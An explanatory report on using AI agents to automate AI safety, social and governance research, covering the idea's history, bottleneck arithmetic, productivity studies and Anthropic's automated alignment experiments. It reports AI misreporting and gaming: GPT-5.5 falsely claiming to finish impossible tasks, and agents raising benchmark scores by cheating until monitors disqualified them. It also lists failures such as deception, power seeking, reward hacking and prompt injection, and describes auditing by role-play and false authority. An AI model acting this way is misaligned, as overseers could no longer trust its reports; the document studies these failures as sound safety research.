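# Using AI to speed up research on AI safety, society and governance

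## What does it mean to use AI to speed up safety, social and governance research?

Before companies and governments can manage advanced artificial intelligence (AI) well, researchers must answer questions about the systems themselves, the societies that adopt them and the rules that should apply to both. Several AI companies and research groups now propose to hand much of this work to AI systems, mostly language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers also run these models as agents, which they give a computer, a goal and a budget. An agent writes code, runs an experiment, processes the results and goes on to the next step, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in.

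### The three research areas

Technical safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. Its main part is alignment research. A typical question is how a developer could detect deception in a model, which is already a practical problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given coding tasks that had no solution. In 29% of the runs, it falsely reported that it had completed the task. The testers knew these reports were false because the tasks were impossible. On an ordinary task, nobody knows beforehand whether such a report will be true, so researchers look for signs of deception in a model's behaviour or internal computations.

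Social research here means studying how people, firms and institutions change as AI spreads. One question is what happens to a society when wages stop being the main income. Most working-age adults now live on their own or a relative's pay, and tax systems and pensions depend on it. If AI systems did most paid work, households would have to live on something else, perhaps state payments or shares in companies. Researchers don't know how that would alter schooling, family life or people's bargaining power with their governments. No country has tried it, so they have to reason from partial cases such as oil-rich states and trials of cash payments.

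Governance research is the study of which laws, institutions, agreements and company rules would handle advanced AI well. One question is how states could verify a treaty limiting the training of AI models. Training takes place in data centres full of specialised chips, and from the outside a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. An inspector with full access could tell the difference, but would also see commercial and military secrets, which gives states a reason to keep inspectors out. A useful answer would set out what to measure, who should measure it and what a state that cheats could still hide.

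### The proposal and the worry

At its simplest, the proposal is that AI should do much of the research on the problems it creates, because it creates them faster than people can study them. Part of its appeal is that there are too few researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers, so every hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. A company can start another copy of an agent in minutes, while training another scientist takes years.

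AI's help with this research may come too late, after AI has displaced people from so much of the economy and the state that they can no longer act on the findings. It may also be wrong in ways that the people relying on it don't notice.

### Where the idea came from

Everything written on this topic before 2025 is now out of date except for its reasoning, because the writers had much weaker AI systems to work with, or none at all.

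The oldest part of that reasoning concerns the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and they can see little of one another's work. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) noted that a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can work well enough even if some people break it, whereas a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People do have some power over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means bringing risk-reducing technologies forward relative to risk-increasing ones. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as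 possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean putting defences in place before many powers can attack. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be roughly neutral.

Bostrom also included superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, among the technologies worth having early. He granted that it had dangers of its own, but argued that people would have to face those at some point anyway, and that in the meantime it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other threats. So the idea that AI might help manage dangerous technology already existed in 2002, though it was mainly about dangers from technologies other than AI.

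Twenty years later Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed using AI to help with research on AI itself. In *alignment mvp*, Leike (2022) borrowed a term from the software business, where a "minimal viable product" is the simplest version of a product that does its job. His version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. People would then need to build only a helper they could trust with the next part of the alignment problem, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The helper could be far from perfect. It would not need access to the open internet, or even have to disclose everything it could about a topic, as long as some of its output was useful.

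Leike gave several reasons for thinking that this would work. Machines are fast and can try many things in parallel, and money can buy more of them, whereas talent was scarce. He also held that judging an idea is often easier than having one, and asked what the best of 100, or of 1,000,000, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like. Most of the plan depends on people being able to pick out the good ideas. Leike accepted this, but argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will not adopt the good proposals of human colleagues either.

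Leike acknowledged that an AI system built to help with alignment might speed up capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able whether or not it makes them safer, by more than it speeds up alignment. Day-to-day alignment experiments resemble ordinary machine-learning work, so a system that can do the first can probably do the second. He replied that machine-learning research was very likely to be automated anyway. If he was right, building the system would not make AI development any faster. But that is no reason to expect safety research to get ahead of capabilities research, which was the aim of Bostrom's proposal.

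OpenAI adopted the aim in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) then announced a team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. Its first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. The team planned to train it using scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. They would validate it by automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic patterns inside the model. They would test the whole procedure by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether their methods detected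 them. The announcement mentioned that superintelligence would also require new institutions for governance, but the automated researcher was to work only on the technical side.

That restriction ended in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith still put alignment at the centre, but he treated it as one application of a broader project he called "AI for AI safety", which uses AI labour to improve a civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the work of making AI systems more capable. If safety work meanwhile depends on people, who are slow and scarce by comparison, they will run out of time unless the amount of work needed is small or developers hold back a great deal.

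Carlsmith then compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. In the first, people do all the research themselves. In the second, they first build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, then continue with their help. He argues that building these systems cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who believes the first route can work should believe the second can too. The argument is sound as a comparison, but it does little to show whether either route is possible, as Carlsmith concedes. People might be unable to build even the helper systems, and he thinks the only options left would then be never building superintelligence or finding ways to enhance human researchers.

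*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, covers the most ground beyond alignment. It groups useful applications by how they would help people facing a catastrophic risk. Forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that works on philosophical questions would help them see what is coming. Other applications would help rival groups agree. A negotiating tool could search many possible deals or process each side's secrets in confidence, and an AI inspector could check compliance with a treaty without leaking the information it had seen. The last group targets particular dangers and includes automated safety research, information security and the monitoring of pandemic pathogens.

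Not everything on that list is research. Helping scholars work out which treaties can be policed is governance research, but a system that polices a treaty is doing part of a government's job. The same piece acknowledges that tools for coordination could also help a small group take and keep power, or could commit humanity to choices it made too early.

Forethought's case for acting now is Bostrom's argument about the order in which technologies arrive, applied to a shorter timescale. When AI improves quickly, gaining a few months may decide whether a protective capability arrives before or after the dangerous one it should counter. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones. Slowing others down creates conflict with them and usually needs wide agreement, whereas anyone can build a useful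 tool without permission. This is a persuasive argument about what a small group can do by itself, but it is harder to say whether that would be enough. A protective tool that arrives three months sooner helps little if the danger arrives a year sooner, and the essay offers examples and reasoning on this point but no measurements.

### Checkable and hard-to-check tasks

How much of this research AI can take over depends a lot on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. A task is checkable if researchers can score its result by a measure that experts accept. Papers in the field also call such tasks "crisp" or "outcome-gradable".

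The experiment by Wen and colleagues contains a clean example. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more able than themselves, and the researchers imitate this by letting a small, weak language model supply the training labels for a larger, stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes. The task is to find a training method that nevertheless brings out what the strong model can do, and the score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

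score = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it had correct labels to learn from. A method that gets the strong model to 75% closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so it scores 0.75. An agent can submit its answers to a server and get a score back without a person having to judge the work.

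A task is hard to check when it has no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging it. Labelling photographs meets only the first condition. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so the labelling is easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues treat as a central case the task of estimating, from all the available evidence, how likely it is that a new model is covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Developers cannot find out by releasing the model somewhere it could do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much it reveals about the new model. The pieces of evidence also share assumptions and methods. Ten reassuring tests that all depend on one mistaken assumption may be worth little more than a single test, and people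 are bad at adjusting for this.

Each research area includes both kinds of task. Within technical safety, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) contrasts deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), which have public benchmarks, with scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows, which rely on human judgement. Even the benchmarks are proxies, since a model can score well on a test of honesty and still mislead its users elsewhere. In social research, a forecast of next year's unemployment rate can be checked against the actual rate, but there is no such check for an account of what people would live for without jobs. A governance researcher can test whether a monitoring device detects a staged breach of a training limit, but it is much harder to test whether rival states would keep to that limit for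 ten years. Carlsmith expects the most trouble where people can evaluate research only by thinking and arguing about it.

### What research agents can do in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes as a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. METR, an independent research organisation, studied Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for 11 weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen about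 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, working largely as an assistant to researchers who remain in control. These findings are about building AI, and they apply to safety work only where the tasks are similar. The broadest trial outside the companies took place on the preprint platform alphaXiv, where 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, on topics and budgets that people had set. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models so that anyone could check a result by running the code, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints without knowing which were which. The agents won on experimental rigour,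 by 9.02 points out of 10 to 7.00, and the humans won on novelty, by 7.45 to 7.05, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). AI judges may favour AI prose, which makes the agents' lead on rigour less impressive and the humans' small lead on novelty somewhat more credible.

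## How does AI speed up research, and what limits the gain?

AI shortens some steps of a research project from weeks to minutes but leaves others almost as slow as before. The steps that stay slow largely determine how much sooner the project ends.

### A research project step by step

A language model can propose fifty research questions in a minute, with arguments for each. One might be whether people who rely on an AI assistant for a year get worse at noticing its mistakes. Someone still has to choose which question to study, and a poor choice wastes the work that follows.

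Next the team has to review earlier research. An agent can search and summarise several hundred papers overnight. The researchers will still want to read the few their own design depends on, since a summary can easily leave out an important flaw. AI can then draft the test questions, write the software and calculate how many participants the study needs. But experiments on people usually need approval from an ethics committee, which may meet only once a month.

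If a study asks about a year of use, collecting the data takes a year. AI can send the reminders and sort the answers, but it can't shorten that year. Many other projects avoid this wait because the data already exist or a computer can generate them. In machine learning, the wait is often for chips, which limit how quickly a training run can finish.

AI greatly speeds up analysis and writing. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall writes that Claude took under an hour to extend one of his published studies, from collecting new data to producing a first draft. The original study took his team several months. OpenAI pays for the series in which the essay appears. The comparison also overstates the speedup, because the original study had already established the research question and method, and a doctoral student later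 checked every line of the AI's work by hand.

Before submitting the paper, the team can run it through an AI reviewing tool that compares the tables with the text and looks for gaps in the argument. The team then waits for the journal's referees, often for months, and the wait may get longer as AI helps researchers submit more papers. Acting on the result also takes time. If the study finds that people do stop noticing mistakes, a company might redesign its assistant or a regulator might write a rule, but either would involve meetings, objections and perhaps a second study to confirm the first.

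### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of a project's original time that AI speeds up, and let k be the number of times faster that share goes. If the whole project used to take 1 unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/k. So the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up factor = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

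If AI does 90 days of a 100-day project 20 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 4.5 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times faster. If AI speeds up only 50 of the days by the same factor, the project takes 52.5 days, which is 1.9 times faster.

Even if AI did its 50 days of work instantly, the other 50 days would remain, so the project would go twice as fast. If AI instead took on another 10 days of the work at its existing speed, the project would go 2.3 times as fast. So once AI is fairly fast, researchers gain more from finding other steps it can do than from speeding up the ones it already does.

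A small p also explains why large savings on single tasks can produce only a small overall gain. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) discusses an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, but people regularly use it for only about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages. The estimated gain in output is around 17%, and METR thinks even that is probably too high.

The formula assumes that the remaining steps take no longer than before, so it may overstate the speed-up if AI produces more work for people to check. Suppose the team in the 90-day example now needs 20 days of checking instead of 10. The project then takes 24.5 days, and the speed-up factor drops from 6.9 to 4.1.

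Running many copies of an agent speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel. A thousand copies can test a thousand variants of a method at once if the tests are independent, but they can't finish a one-year study in less than a year or choose the right follow-up experiment before they know the previous result. They could run every possible follow-up in advance, but if a project consists of five experiments in a row, and each result could point to any of ten next experiments, covering every path would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 experiments instead of five. Someone would also have to think of all the options beforehand.

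Copies also need people to direct them. Hall's laboratory grew to more than ten research fellows, each overseeing their own agents, although he had expected AI to make it smaller. It grew because he found that a person had to supply the ideas and the judgement.

### How much faster do people work with AI?

Using the formula requires a value for k, and people are bad at estimating it from experience. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

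That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

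Other methods give higher numbers and have different weaknesses. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from seven METR technical staff at work to estimate that they finished AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. Its author believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower.

The speed-up on a task can overstate the real gain, partly because people take on different tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour, and it would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She did that task 20 times faster. But if the chart was worth only two hours of her time, she wouldn't have made it without AI, and her real gain is one hour. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks on which the apparent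 speed-up far exceeds the added value.

METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, including researchers, academics and PhD students, how much more value they produced with AI, instead of how much time it saved them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, but METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. That caution seems justified, given how wrong the developers were in 2025.

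### What happens to the gain in later steps

The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from software, where every change leaves a dated record. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that colleagues can check before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

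The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but not all of that increase came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The company put no limit on spending on the tools, so even this estimate is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

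Review couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The company coped largely by reviewing less with people and more with AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
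| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and the study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But its measures would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands any more. The company kept its speed by cutting back on checking, which is slow. A safety team has less freedom to do that, because checking is often the whole purpose of its work.

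AI development itself shows signs of the same habit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it.

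In software development, the gain shrinks before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers made 180% more commits, which are the small saved changes that make up a program. They worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but people didn't use the new apps more in total than they had used earlier ones. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

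The size of this loss depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving his own view, uses a general formula in which s stands for the elasticity:

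speed-up factor = (p × k^(s − 1) + (1 − p))^(1/(s − 1))

When s = 0, this formula reduces to the bottleneck formula. If AI does half the work infinitely fast, the maximum speedup is 2x at s = 0, about 2.5x at s = 0.25 and 4x at s = 0.5. When s is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit, and at exactly 1 the formula reduces to k^p. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which is close to a strict bottleneck.

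Kwa is more optimistic about research at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that they would be unlikely to have produced so much code if extra code were worthless without more of everything else that research needs. He assumes that coding used to take half their time, infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 and estimates that coding agents let each researcher achieve about 2.5 times as much. The true figure could be below 2 if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if much of the new code is barely useful.

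Even a large gain in each researcher's productivity speeds up the company's research by less, because experiments also need chips. By a rule of thumb that Kwa cites, if researchers achieve 2.83 times as much with the same computing power, research and development goes only 1.77 times faster. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity has better evidence behind it than Kwa's, because it draws on measured releases by many developers, while Kwa's draws on one company's count of lines of code. But their elasticity describes ordinary software, and AI research may leave more room to replace careful thought with extra experiments.

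### Carrying out research and judging it

Writing code is only part of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the whole process, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is facing data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

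The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' early ideas, but gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their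 budget for model use unspent.

Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool rated the early drafts more favorably, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Neither agent started again, although both had most of the information they needed to see that the projects were failing.

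It is unclear whether the AI reviewers were good judges. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The study has other limits. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team also required a paper at the end, which may have led an agent with no good result to write up a bad one. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research.

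In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents could tell from the score when an idea had failed, but those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was large enough to rule out a hypothesis, which objection was fatal and when to start again. A researcher who looked in after five hours might have sent the personas agent back to the methods it had skipped, in a short conversation. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that kind of supervision, but it is closer to how most scientists would use an agent. If a researcher's decisions of this kind take up a tenth of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project can go at most ten times faster, and only if judging an agent's work takes no longer than judging one's own.

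## What has AI achieved in technical safety research so far?

AI agents have had their clearest successes in safety research on problems where they get a score after each attempt. Most of the published evidence comes from two experiments Anthropic reported in 2026. In both, agents found training methods that scored higher than those of human researchers, although the agents could make far more attempts.

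### Weak models teaching strong ones

In the first experiment, by Wen and colleagues, a small, error-prone language model (the teacher) labels the training examples for a larger one (the student). Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and Burns and colleagues had already studied it in 2023. A student that merely copies its teacher also copies the mistakes. But the student often has information that the labels lack, and a good training method gets it to use that information.

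Wen and colleagues score a method by the share of the gap between the two models that it closes, which they call the performance gap recovered (PGR). In an earlier study by the research group EleutherAI, students beat weak teachers across 21 language datasets, but most of the group's attempts to improve on the basic method failed.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

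Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, starting with the code for those methods. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, but they could share findings on a forum and copy one another's code. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of agent time, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

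One method the agents found treats both models' judgments as fallible. Before training, it asks the student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and combines the two models' judgments with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the student gives reply B a probability of 80%, while the teacher picks A on a kind of example where it is right 60% of the time. The odds in favour of A are (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. The student therefore trains on a label of 73% for B instead of the teacher's label, A. After training, the student is more accurate, so the method uses its new predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again and trains it once more. This method reached a PGR of 0.78.

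Another method, which reached 0.75, ranks the training examples by how well the teacher's labels fit the similarities the student finds between them, then discards the lower half. The researchers described this idea as alien but found most of the others simple and intuitive. Understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising them would have.

The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different, vague direction to start from, such as inspecting the student's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team progressed more slowly and reached a lower final score, though still almost three times the human score.

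In smaller trials during development, agents performed worse with more detailed guidance, whether the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps or gave them a list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. The fixed sequence led them to run full experiments too early. Agents that planned their own work tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption before committing to it.

### Results on other data and at production scale

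Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether two of the best methods worked on other tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics.

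The researchers also tried the two-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems with which Anthropic trains its commercial models. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, well below the best result of 0.97, so the trial doesn't show whether the best method would have worked. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the trial as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's announcement also refers to the agents' most effective method, but the full report by Wen and colleagues identifies the method tested as the two-witness method.

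The two-witness method failed because Sonnet 4's untrained opinions about the replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those opinions badly, since they had the model choose between two letters without reasoning first. This is plausible, but they hadn't tested it. They also concluded that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, and the uneven results on code support this.

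The score of 0.97 should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents could query the test server without limit and so were partly selecting methods that happened to suit that test. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. The mathematics and code results are better evidence of progress, and suggest that the agents found at least one method of some general value.

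### Repairing ten kinds of failure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small open models so that they stopped misbehaving in one of ten ways:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer when the user disagrees |
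| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of a trick in the wording |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
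| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success instead of the user's actual wish |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and explained it in a short paper before seeing any result, so that the agent couldn't invent the reasoning afterwards. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model, and shared the score with the other agents.

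The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one easy test. The geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its score is zero.

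The researchers designed much of the study in response to the cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected anything that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also withheld one benchmark for each failure. The agents knew they would be tested on it, but not which benchmark it was or what it contained. Afterwards, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found attempted cheating in 39, none of which the study reported as its best methods.

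Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-ranked method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. In a separate run on prompt injection, agents worked on only one benchmark and closed 71% of its gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one benchmark they hadn't seen and lost 12% on another. In runs on single jailbreak benchmarks, almost none of the gain carried over either.

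The protection against damage to the models' other abilities was weaker. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But the samples were so small that a drop could reach roughly 11 to 13 points before it counted as clear. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* also appeared under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The wording in that version, which describes capability as "largely" preserved, fits the figures better.

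### How the agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the participants earned $150.

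The researchers rightly decline to call this a direct comparison. The human participants submitted written proposals, which the research team carried out. The participants never saw the results, so they couldn't fix their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A single trial run would have shown the participants that something was wrong, and the agents got many such runs.

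The agents' score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark guards against this error in testing whether a method works at all, but the comparison with humans used the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to raise their scores.

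The most striking figures exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six proposals, whereas the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs. Anthropic says in the same announcement that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

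Those two methods were quite similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The human proposal focused on questions where the model had already given in to pressure. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones.

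The agents generally searched through known techniques more than they invented new ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising, the work on power seeking produced a much safer model in later tests, but the work on sycophancy produced a worse one.

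Human ideas didn't help the agents as starting points either. The agents' final scores were about the same in 30 runs that began with a human proposal as in 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the variety was gone after about 20 methods. This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong experiment, where different starting directions helped a lot. The results could differ because the later agents ran on a stronger model, because they began with a literature survey, or because the human proposals were detailed recipes, whereas the earlier directions were deliberately vague.

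The result suggests that people and agents could divide the work sensibly. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try many methods and people refine the promising ones. This should work best for failures that show up quickly. Studying a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days would take many long test runs, and Chen and colleagues worry that safety work could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

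### Automated audits and repairs

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has one AI model look for bad behaviour in another, rather than using the same questions every time as a fixed benchmark does. A person writes a short instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the conversation. In the ten-failure study, for example, the auditor might hide a harmful request inside a role-play or falsely claim authority, and the judge rated the worst behaviour it found from 1 (safe) to 10.

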